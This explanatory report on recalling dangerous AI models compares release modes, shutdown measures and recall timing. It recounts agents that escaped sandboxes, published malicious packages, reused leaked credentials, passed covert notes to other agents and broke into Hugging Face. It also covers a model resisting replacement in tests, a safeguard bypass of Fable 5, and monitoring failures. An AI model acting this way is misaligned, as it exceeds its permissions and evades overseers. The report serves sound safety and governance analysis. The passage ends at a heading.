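# Recalling or shutting down a dangerous AI model: what API, customer-cloud and open-weight release allow

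## What recalling an AI model means and who holds the switch

Recalling an AI model means trying to end the use of a model that its developer has already released, usually because the model has turned out to be dangerous. A carmaker recalls cars by asking owners to return them, but an AI developer either has nothing to ask for, because the model never left its machines, or has released copies to people who may not answer or whom it cannot find. What a recall can achieve therefore depends largely on how the developer released the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through a recall in June 2026.

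Suppose a developer learns, a week after release, that its new model will break into company networks when a user asks, and occasionally without being asked. If the model runs only on the developer's own machines and customers send it requests over the internet, the developer can block every request and shut down every running copy within an hour. If the developer has installed copies on its customers' systems, it can do little in that hour beyond writing to the customers. Each copy runs until the customer stops it, and a customer whose systems have no internet connection may learn of the problem late. If the developer has put the model up for download, it can take down its own download page and publish a warning, but everyone who already has the file can keep using the model.

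### Who has the file, and who runs it

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model gives useful answers. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips, which then compute an output for each request. Engineers call this computation inference. A busy service runs many copies of the same weights at once. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

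The hardware needed to run a model varies widely. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000, even when its weights are stored at reduced precision. A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer. The price of chips stops few determined people from running the larger models, because cloud companies rent out the same machines.

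A hosted model runs only on machines that its developer operates or rents, and its weights stay there. People use it through an app or an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request goes through those machines, so the developer can, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, monitor API users, limit their rate of use and block them at any time.

In a managed cloud service, a cloud company runs the model for its own customers. As with an API, customers receive answers and never the weights, but the developer's position is quite different. On Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's replies. Some developers require human review of use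 as a condition of offering their models there, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's own staff do this review and share no customer content with the developer. A developer could therefore learn of a dangerous use from Amazon, the victim or the press, but is unlikely to detect it through its own monitoring.

Private deployment goes a step further, with the developer or a contractor installing the model in an environment that the customer controls. Banks, hospitals and defence ministries have clear reasons to want this. Solaiman and colleagues list the attractions of running a model on one's own hardware, among them privacy, steady access and the certainty of keeping the same version without depending on outsiders. Each of these attractions is also an obstacle to recall, and a supplier that cannot change or remove a customer's model cannot switch it off.

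An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run, alter and pass on. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the decisive boundary at the point where weights become public. Before that point, the developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down. Afterward, the developer can do none of these things to copies that others hold, and in that sense the release is irreversible.

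| Release mode | Who holds the weights | Who controls the hardware | Who sees the use | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer | The developer, or a data centre it rents from | The developer | The developer, for all users at once |
| Managed cloud service | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company; each customer sees its own use | The cloud company, which the developer has to ask |
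| Private deployment | The developer and each customer | Each customer | Each customer | Each customer, for its own copy |
| Open-weight model, or a stolen copy of any model | Anyone who has obtained the file | Each holder, or whoever rents machines to the holder | Each holder | Each holder, or the owner of the rented machines |

The table's rows describe typical arrangements, and a contract can change an entry. For example, a cloud company might contractually agree to stop serving a model within an hour of the developer's request.

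Theft can move a model to the bottom of the table without any decision by its developer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from over 30 countries, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen copy resembles an open-weight copy but is worse, because the model is likely to be among the most capable and nobody has prepared it for use outside the developer's safeguards. The developer can still switch off its own service, but doing so would cut off every paying customer and leave the thief's copy running.

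### Ways of stopping a model

The EU's AI Act, in the text that the European Commission publishes, defines a recall broadly, as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. The Act defines withdrawal separately, as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*). This distinction fits downloadable models well, because a developer that deletes its download page has withdrawn the model from further supply but has not recalled the copies people already have. Return is a poor fit for these models, since a person can send a file back and still keep a copy.

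Systematic thinking about what developers can do after release goes back to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023). Most work on catastrophic AI risk at that time dealt with tests before release, and the paper found very little public material on what to do if those tests missed something. It borrows the practice of incident response from cybersecurity, in which an organisation prepares, monitors, acts and then repairs. Its list of measures, which builds on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, runs from blocking single users, through caps on requests and filters on outputs, to full shutdown. The proposal covers only models whose developer, or another company upstream of the user, still controls access. *Deployment corrections* considers such restrictions largely unenforceable for open models.

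Five measures at the severe end of the range are easy to confuse, because people call all of them "shutting the model down".

With access revocation, the developer's servers reject requests from an account, a customer or every user, but the model still exists. Revocation takes effect quickly and the developer can reverse it just as quickly, so it is the natural first step when the evidence is still limited.

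In a rollback, the developer replaces the faulty version with an earlier one, so customers keep a working service. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues consider the case where nobody can be sure of that and the developer has to pull earlier versions as well.

Deprecation is the scheduled retirement of a model version, normally with notice so that customers can move their software to a newer one. This routine process is much too slow for an emergency, but it gives the developer practice at part of a recall, because it shows which customers still depend on the old version.

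Shutting down running copies of a model ends the processes that perform inference. An operator can do this in software or, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, by cutting power to the part of the data centre where the model runs. The weights stay in storage, so anyone with access to them can start the model again.

Deletion destroys the stored weights too, by erasing the files or wrecking the disks. It removes only the copies, including backups, that the person deleting them can find. It also prevents investigators from running experiments on the model later. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic (2026) re-ran the models from chosen points in the records, changed the evidence they were shown and checked whether they behaved differently. A developer with secure storage therefore has good reason to stop a dangerous model but keep its weights.

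### What stays behind when the model stops

Many recent models work as agents. Software around the model turns its outputs into actions, such as running a command or filling in a web form, and feeds the results back as the next input. Each action needs a new round of inference, so stopping inference stops the agent at its next step. However, the accounts, files and programs it has already created remain on other people's machines.

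An incident in Anthropic's assessment shows how far such leftovers can spread. Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise that its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. The model found a disposable email provider, registered an account at PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's real database. Switching Mythos 5 off at that moment would not have removed the package or revoked the leaked credentials.

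Later agents can also use what an earlier agent leaves behind. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters off. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI could end its own test runs, but it needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left.

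Often one organisation can stop the model and a different one has to clean up after it. That same month, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Hugging Face closed the two routes by which the attacker had run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and changed its credentials. Hugging Face had done this work before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), when OpenAI got in touch about credentials it had found in its own investigation, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

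### Rogue AI and misuse by people

These incidents differ from the older worry about criminals using AI. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the model as a tool. A rogue AI pursues ends that its operators did not authorise, and they fail to constrain it. Real cases can fall between the two. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the exercise they had been given, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. They used unauthorised means to pursue an authorised end. AISI likewise attributes the behaviour it saw to agents pursuing their assigned task, and says nobody had instructed them to deceive anyone.

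The same switches work on a model helping a criminal and on a runaway agent, because both depend on inference. Once the running copy is shut down, neither can produce more output. A defender can therefore act before establishing intent, which may take weeks.

The distinction matters more for deciding how much to switch off. If one customer is misusing a sound model, the developer can revoke only that customer's access. If the fault lies in the model, any account may produce the same behaviour, and the case for stopping all copies is much stronger. A rogue system might also try to copy its weights to machines the switch does not control. If it succeeded, it would belong in the bottom row of the table, as it would if its weights were stolen.

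### Recall time and coverage

Two quantities make it possible to compare recalls across release modes. Neither is an established measure; both are bookkeeping devices introduced here. The first is recall time, which runs from the first dangerous act to the end of use:

recall time = detection + attribution + decision + execution

Detection ends when someone notices that something is wrong. Attribution ends when they know which model is behind it and who runs it. Decision ends when someone orders a stop, and execution ends when the copies have stopped.

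In the AISI incident, the agents misbehaved between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, an alarm flagged data leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and within an hour AISI had terminated every run and isolated the machines. Detection therefore took up to roughly three days, and the other three stages together took at most an hour. Attribution was easy because AISI was running the agents itself.

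OpenAI found this harder. Fortune (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 9 through 13. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI connected the breach with its own models only on July 20, so the company best placed to stop the attack didn't know of its own involvement until a week after the attack ended. Detection can take even longer. In August 2026, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, in a run that took between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

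These figures probably overstate the delay for a model in ordinary public use, because Anthropic's and AISI's incidents arose in tests without the usual filters. Anthropic reports that the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it examined most closely. Even so, where one organisation ran all the copies, shutting the model down took little time. AISI could have saved days with better monitoring but would have saved only minutes with a faster shutdown mechanism.

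Coverage, the other quantity, is the share of usable copies that a recall reaches:

coverage = usable copies reached ÷ all usable copies

A copy is usable if its holder has or can rent the hardware to run it. For a hosted model that nobody has stolen, the developer can reach full coverage in a single step. With private deployments, coverage rises as customers switch off their copies. If fifty customers hold copies and forty-five have switched theirs off after a week, coverage is 90 percent, and the recall is still under way at the other five. With open weights, any coverage figure is a guess because people copy the file from one another and nobody records how many usable copies exist.

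A high percentage of copies recalled can also be misleading, because the measure counts a hospital's copy the same as a criminal's. The holders who comply first are likely to be those who were doing no harm, so the last few percent of copies may pose most of the danger.

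## Stopping a model that only its developer serves

A developer that hosts its own model usually has options between leaving it alone and switching it off. It can slow the model down, block one customer, remove the model's tools or restore an earlier version, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining such measures to suit the threat. Ansari's more recent *Beyond Training* (2026) lists twenty ways to govern a model while it runs. Commercial products already support fifteen of them, judging by documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One of the fifteen is a shutdown mechanism with four options: limiting requests, suspending a customer, deprecating a model version with notice and, in a catastrophe, terminating the whole platform.

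Only the last two of the four settings take a model away from everybody, and one of those follows a timetable while the other closes the business. A developer with a dangerous model will usually want to withdraw that one version from all customers immediately, which none of the four settings does. O'Brien and colleagues include this measure and nothing technical prevents it, but the procedures Ansari found in the companies' documents deal mostly with misbehaving customers and scheduled retirements.

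### Measures that leave the model running

A cap on requests is the mildest step. Providers already cap requests to manage billing and share out scarce chips, so tightening a cap means changing a number in an existing system. By Ansari's figures, Anthropic lets a customer on its lowest tier send 50 requests a minute and one on its fourth tier 4,000. Caps suit harms that grow with volume, such as a flood of disinformation. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit, making it practical for the first time to run agents without a break. Journalists then discover that someone is using those agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it had exempted in advance. Other honest customers wait longer, and the heaviest users' software starts to receive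 error messages. A cap cannot prevent a harm that needs only one answer, and a patient attacker can get around it by spreading requests over many accounts.

Suspending an account requires evidence against a particular user, such as a series of prompts asking for malware. Most honest users never notice, but suspension harms people whom the developer wrongly suspects. It also harms the customers of any company that has built a product on the model, since suspending that company's account cuts them all off. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can hardly tell these indirect users apart unless its business customers verify identities and share data. A suspended user may return under another name, and suspension does not fix a fault in the model itself. The developer can also block everyone except approved customers. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company facing skilled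 attackers rejects even that option because the attackers could break into an approved account and keep using the model.

If a model runs as an agent, the developer can remove its tools without cutting off its users. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on web browsing, calls to other software and the model's freedom to set itself new sub-goals. Such limits suit a model that gives acceptable answers but takes unacceptable actions. People who only chat with the model lose little, but a company that sells an agent built on it may have nothing left to sell. Their effect depends on where the tools run. Ansari found that OpenAI offers its own isolated environment where agents can execute commands, whereas Anthropic's command-line tool only defines the format of a request and leaves the customer to execute it. A developer can immediately remove a tool from its own servers, but if the customer runs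 the tool, the developer can at most stop the model from requesting it. Agents may also regain internet access through a route left open by accident, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Filters check requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous, and the developer can tighten them to block at a lower level of suspicion. They work best when the danger has a recognisable form, such as a virus genome or code that resembles malware. They have to work automatically, because the damage is done once a dangerous design reaches the user. Stricter filters also refuse more legitimate requests from security researchers and virologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the filters are meant to block. Attackers can disguise a request or split it into pieces that each look harmless. Customers who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) can weaken its built-in refusals, but this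 doesn't affect a separate filter on the developer's servers.

Ansari also rated the twenty mechanisms, which include monitoring and verification as well as enforcement, against users at three levels of capability. Ansari judged thirteen adequate against the least capable users, six against the middle group and only three against users with the resources of a state. These are one researcher's judgements, and they rate each mechanism alone, though a developer would combine several. They still suggest that the measures that burden honest customers least work best against casual misuse, and a recall is more likely to involve something worse.

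### Measures that take the model away

A rollback makes sense when an update introduces a fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that the company carried out on its own initiative in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which OpenAI regarded as a possible danger to mental health. By Sunday, April 27, after two days of watching usage and reading feedback, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect while engineers prepared a better fix. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took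 around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company corrected it within about five days of the first faulty answer. OpenAI could have acted sooner, because some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, a trial with a small group of users went well, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have checked the testers' impression. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

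The case was also easy because a trusted earlier version existed and the new one was only four days old, so nobody had yet built a business on it. Honest users lost little beyond the update's improvements. A rollback helps much less with a wholly new model, because its predecessor may lack the abilities that customers bought the new one for.

Disabling the version for all customers is the better choice when any account might produce the harm and no filter reliably blocks it. But it also seriously harms honest users. Their software breaks, they may move to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. They recommend agreeing in advance on a substitute, such as an older model, conventional software or human staff, and stating in the contract that the developer may withdraw the model. They also note that the early withdrawals came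 very soon after release. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Hardly anyone could have depended on either by then, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once customers did. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested this concern on a commercial model.

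A developer that disables a model version on its own platform can also disable the models fine-tuned from it. OpenAI applies a base model's shutdown date to every fine-tuned variant that customers have made from it. But blocking customers' access does not stop the copies the developer runs internally, which may be writing code for its staff, undergoing tests or helping to train other models.

Stopping all running copies prevents the developer, as well as its customers, from using the model. A developer takes this step when it suspects that the model is dangerous even in the hands of its own staff. Customers who have already lost access are not affected further, unless the developer cuts power to machines that also run other models. The developer's researchers, however, can no longer run the experiments that might explain the fault. The developer can also stop only the copies it knows about.

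Locking away a model's weights helps prevent a careless colleague, a thief or another agent with access to the research systems from restarting it. In July 2026, OpenAI moved the checkpoints (saved versions) of a misbehaving research model into restricted storage, removed the copies its researchers had been using and began changing the keys that protect the files, according to its technical report published the following month. If the model is already off, locking away its weights doesn't affect legitimate users. It also doesn't stop copies that have already left the developer's systems, or models trained on the dangerous model's output, which the developer has to track down separately. OpenAI also stopped work on the models derived from its research model.

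All of these measures depend on a developer that wants to use them. Ansari rated the same twenty mechanisms against an uncooperative operator with a state's resources and found seventeen inadequate and three partly useful. An outsider who wants to stop a hosted model therefore has to persuade or compel the company that runs it.

### Retirement with notice

Developers routinely withdraw models from customers, but they usually give weeks or months of notice. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and image models, and perhaps two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and the company keeps close to that minimum. On November 23, 2026, it told customers that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop on January 22, 2027, 60 days later. Both companies recommend a replacement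 model and urge customers to test it before the old one is withdrawn. Anthropic also lets customers export a record of which models each of their access keys still calls.

OpenAI's notice periods for retiring a model apply unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. That exception lets OpenAI use retirement as a recall, but customers can't plan for it because it sets no minimum notice and doesn't describe which concerns count. A hospital that runs its scheduling on a model can prepare for a shutdown six months away, but to handle one the same day it needs a substitute already connected and tested.

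A retirement also ends differently from a recall. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include that some users value a particular model, that researchers want to study old ones, and that models might conceivably have interests of their own. Anthropic also hopes that a model facing storage will resist shutdown less than one facing destruction. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, by ethical means where it could, and took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way. Whether the policy will reduce such resistance is an open question, but it also affects recalls, because it in effect rules out deletion as the normal final step. Anthropic therefore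 keeps whatever is dangerous about a retired model on its disks and has to guard it indefinitely.

A developer can retire a model and still let people use it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its app and, on request, through the API, as *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. A customer, journalist or regulator who reads that a model has been retired still has to check who can use it.

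Users can make it hard to withdraw a model when there is no emergency, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. One protest post on Reddit drew 10,000 upvotes. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by the Sunday after the launch, chief executive Sam Altman had promised to bring the model back. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o again on February 13. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), though given ChatGPT's size that could still mean several hundred thousand people.

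Even this second retirement happened in stages. Business customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could continue to reach it through the API. OpenAI did not tell developers until October 14, 2026 that it would shut the model down on January 14, 2027. That gave them three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy promises six for generally available models. The withdrawal will have taken about seventeen months from the first attempt to the planned end, whereas OpenAI removed a faulty update to the same model in about a day.

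*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the #keep4o campaign. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Others had practical objections: they had tuned their work around GPT-4o and lost it without warning, which one called a huge blow to business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines a larger collection of about 57,000 posts and identifies the handling of the transition as a separate theme, which includes notice periods, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements. Nearly a tenth of the posts concerned users' rights and the limits of a provider's power to change a model. Neither study can show how common these views were among all users, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post.

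Longer notice would answer the practical objections, but it might do little to reduce users' attachment to a model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, a tendency that became excessive in April 2025. If OpenAI had discovered a serious danger in the model that August, it would have faced the same protests while trying to explain a technical finding. It gave way within days over customers' preferences, so it might have been slow to resist them over safety. The public might also have been more understanding if the danger had been clear. The episode offers no evidence either way, since OpenAI never claimed that it was removing GPT-4o for safety.

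### OpenAI's response to its own agents, May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had more control over a dangerous model than any developer has over a released one. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype with no customers. It was running on OpenAI's machines, in a test that OpenAI could have ended at any time. In that test, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit software flaws from inside a sandbox, a computer environment that is supposed to have no route to the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part. The dates and times below come from OpenAI's technical report, and all times are in UTC.

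The first signs appeared during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another notes on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. On May 26, some of them used that server to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team observed an agent using the server as a message board, and also observed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who would handle the July incident did not learn what these observations meant.

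On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights on the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to ExploitGym the same day. They noted that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

Late on July 4 the package server failed under the load of agent activity. On July 5 responders found that the agents had taken it over, so they took it offline, preserved its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt server online the next day and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

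OpenAI repaired the server competently, but it had only restricted one tool and left the model running. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

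The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 on July 19, when agents were again gaining administrator rights on OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys and gained further control of a research cluster. OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs on July 20, the same day it connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face.

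The model itself took longer to stop. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down every job involving its family of research models and locked the weights. On July 25, OpenAI ended all training and inference on the model and its derivatives. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had overlooked because the checkpoint handled so little traffic. OpenAI had full control of the hardware but no complete list of its own copies, so even when a developer hosts its own model, a shutdown can miss copies that the developer believes it has covered.

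### Why the June alert did not stop the run

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, but it does not explain the advice of June 27 in detail. One likely reason for the advice is that ExploitGym exists to make models attack software, so signs of an attack can look like the test working as intended. Fear of the consequences of stopping is a weaker explanation, because stopping would only have delayed an experiment and inconvenienced some researchers. The responders seem to have asked whether the evidence required them to stop, and nobody had decided in advance how much evidence would be enough.

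OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe monitoring alerts is false. A rule like this would probably have ended the June run, since the responders had by then confirmed that the alert was real. It might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because other runs could have taken the same path once evaluations resumed. OpenAI is also building tools that halt evaluations by type across the company, and a mechanism that ends a run when paged staff do not answer.

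O'Brien and colleagues had recommended much of this in 2023. They wanted developers to set thresholds beforehand, name the people who decide, automate the response where humans would be too slow, and consider giving many employees the power to stop a model, as Toyota did with the cord that lets any worker halt the production line. They also warned that too many false alarms wear out the people who receive them. A thirty-minute rule causes little disruption in a laboratory, but in a public service with hundreds of millions of users it would turn every unresolved alarm into an outage. A developer would need milder measures to use while it investigates, such as suspending accounts or removing tools.

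Better monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the reasoning its models write down as they work, and it estimates that these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even if the estimate is right, an earlier alert helps only if the security team then makes the right decision, and on June 27 the alert had already reached the people responsible for responding.

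In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October that the company had taken two months to detect and report the incident. Anthropic could have switched the model off at any time during those two months, but it did not know it had a reason to.

### Where the time went

The table splits the recall time in each of these cases into stages. OpenAI's incident appears twice because its timing depends on which act counts as the first dangerous one.

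| Case | Detection and attribution | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, from its release on April 24, 2025 | About 3 days | Less than a day | About a day |
| OpenAI's agents, from the takeover of the internal server on June 26, 2026 | About a day | 22 days | About a day for the test, 10 days for the last known copy |
| OpenAI's agents, from the break-in at Hugging Face on July 11, 2026 | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Under 6 hours from the alert | As above |
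| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | About 2 months, including the time to report it | Not known | Not known |

The decision to stop the model took by far the longest, counting from the takeover of an internal server on June 26. If the count starts on July 11 instead, detection took up nearly all the time before the first stop. June 26 is the more useful starting point because the takeover was itself dangerous and OpenAI knew about it within a day. OpenAI could have stopped the June run within hours of the first alert, two weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. Execution took ten days, most of which OpenAI spent finding and securing the remaining copies of the model after the harmful runs had ended.

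## The recall of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, about four and a half hours after the US government ordered it to restrict the models. Unlike the research prototype that OpenAI shut down that July, Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, partly through other companies' clouds. Anthropic thought the recall was a mistake. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

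Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and patch flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that filter out help with cyberattacks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that customers could use Fable 5 on launch day through Anthropic's API, AWS and Microsoft Foundry. Fable 5 was also available that day through Google's cloud and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

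### From Amazon's report to the order

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that it reached the White House almost by accident. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

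Accounts of the next day differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1pm Eastern, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Both accounts could be accurate if the officials first made a request and then a demand. Both models were still available when the 90 minutes ended.

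The formal directive arrived at 5:21pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees export controls, and it warned of civil and criminal penalties.

### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive required government approval before Anthropic could offer either model to a foreign national, inside or outside the United States, but it did not order a shutdown. The government was applying a "deemed export" standard, under which giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

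A developer can roughly block a country by checking where requests come from, and Anthropic already barred use from China. But a user's location does not show their citizenship. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company suspended access for everyone. Checking its own account holders would not have been enough, because many people used Fable 5 inside another company's product, where Anthropic could not easily tell them apart.

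The recall therefore went well beyond the order, cutting off American users it did not cover. Nationality checks set up in advance might have let some of them keep access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. The checks would burden users, who would have to prove their citizenship, and employers, who would have to bar some engineers from tools that their colleagues use.

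### When access ended

Public notices show the rough order of events but not the exact moment of cutoff. IsDown, a website that copies companies' status pages, preserves two of them. Anthropic's notice for its app and API is timestamped 00:50 UTC on June 13, or 8:50pm Eastern on June 12 (*We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Amazon's notice for Bedrock, its managed cloud service, followed at 01:26 UTC (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). In it, Amazon said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

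| Service | Evidence of the cutoff | Eastern time | Time after the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's app and API | Status notice | 8:50pm, June 12 | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Status notice | 9:26pm, June 12 | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| Fable 5 users in general | Press reports | About 10pm, June 12 | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot | Note on the launch announcement | June 12, no hour given | Not known |
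| Netlify's AI Gateway | Notice that requests were failing | 4:25am, June 13 | 11 hours 4 minutes |
| Google Cloud | No dated notice found | Not known | Not known |
| Microsoft Foundry | No dated notice found | Not known | Not known |

A company can post a notice before, during or after the cutoff, so the time of a notice doesn't establish when access ended. Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported failures at 08:25 UTC, but those requests had probably been failing for hours. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved on June 15, more than two weeks before Fable 5 came back. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's arrival on June 9 but neither its suspension nor its return. Access must have ended both there and on Microsoft Foundry, since Anthropic wrote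 on June 30 that it would re-enable both. For Anthropic's own service, the best estimate comes from Axios, which reported that users lost access by about 10pm. On that estimate, the recall took a little over four and a half hours to carry out.

The decision took longer, roughly a day from Jassy's call to the directive. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass in at most two days. The total time for the recall is harder to state because there may have been no dangerous act to count from. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that had led to a harmful result.

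Conditions for this recall were unusually good. The government feared misuse by people, and the model did not resist. Anthropic, an American company, obeyed the order within hours while publicly disagreeing with it, and it knew which cloud companies to ask. It also only had to revoke access. It kept the weights and presumably kept running the model internally, since it spent the next two weeks building and testing a new safeguard. The recall therefore provides no evidence about how quickly a developer could stop every running copy or find one that had escaped. Even four and a half hours is long enough for a rogue AI to do a lot of damage, as OpenAI's agents did in a similar interval that July.

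### What customers lost

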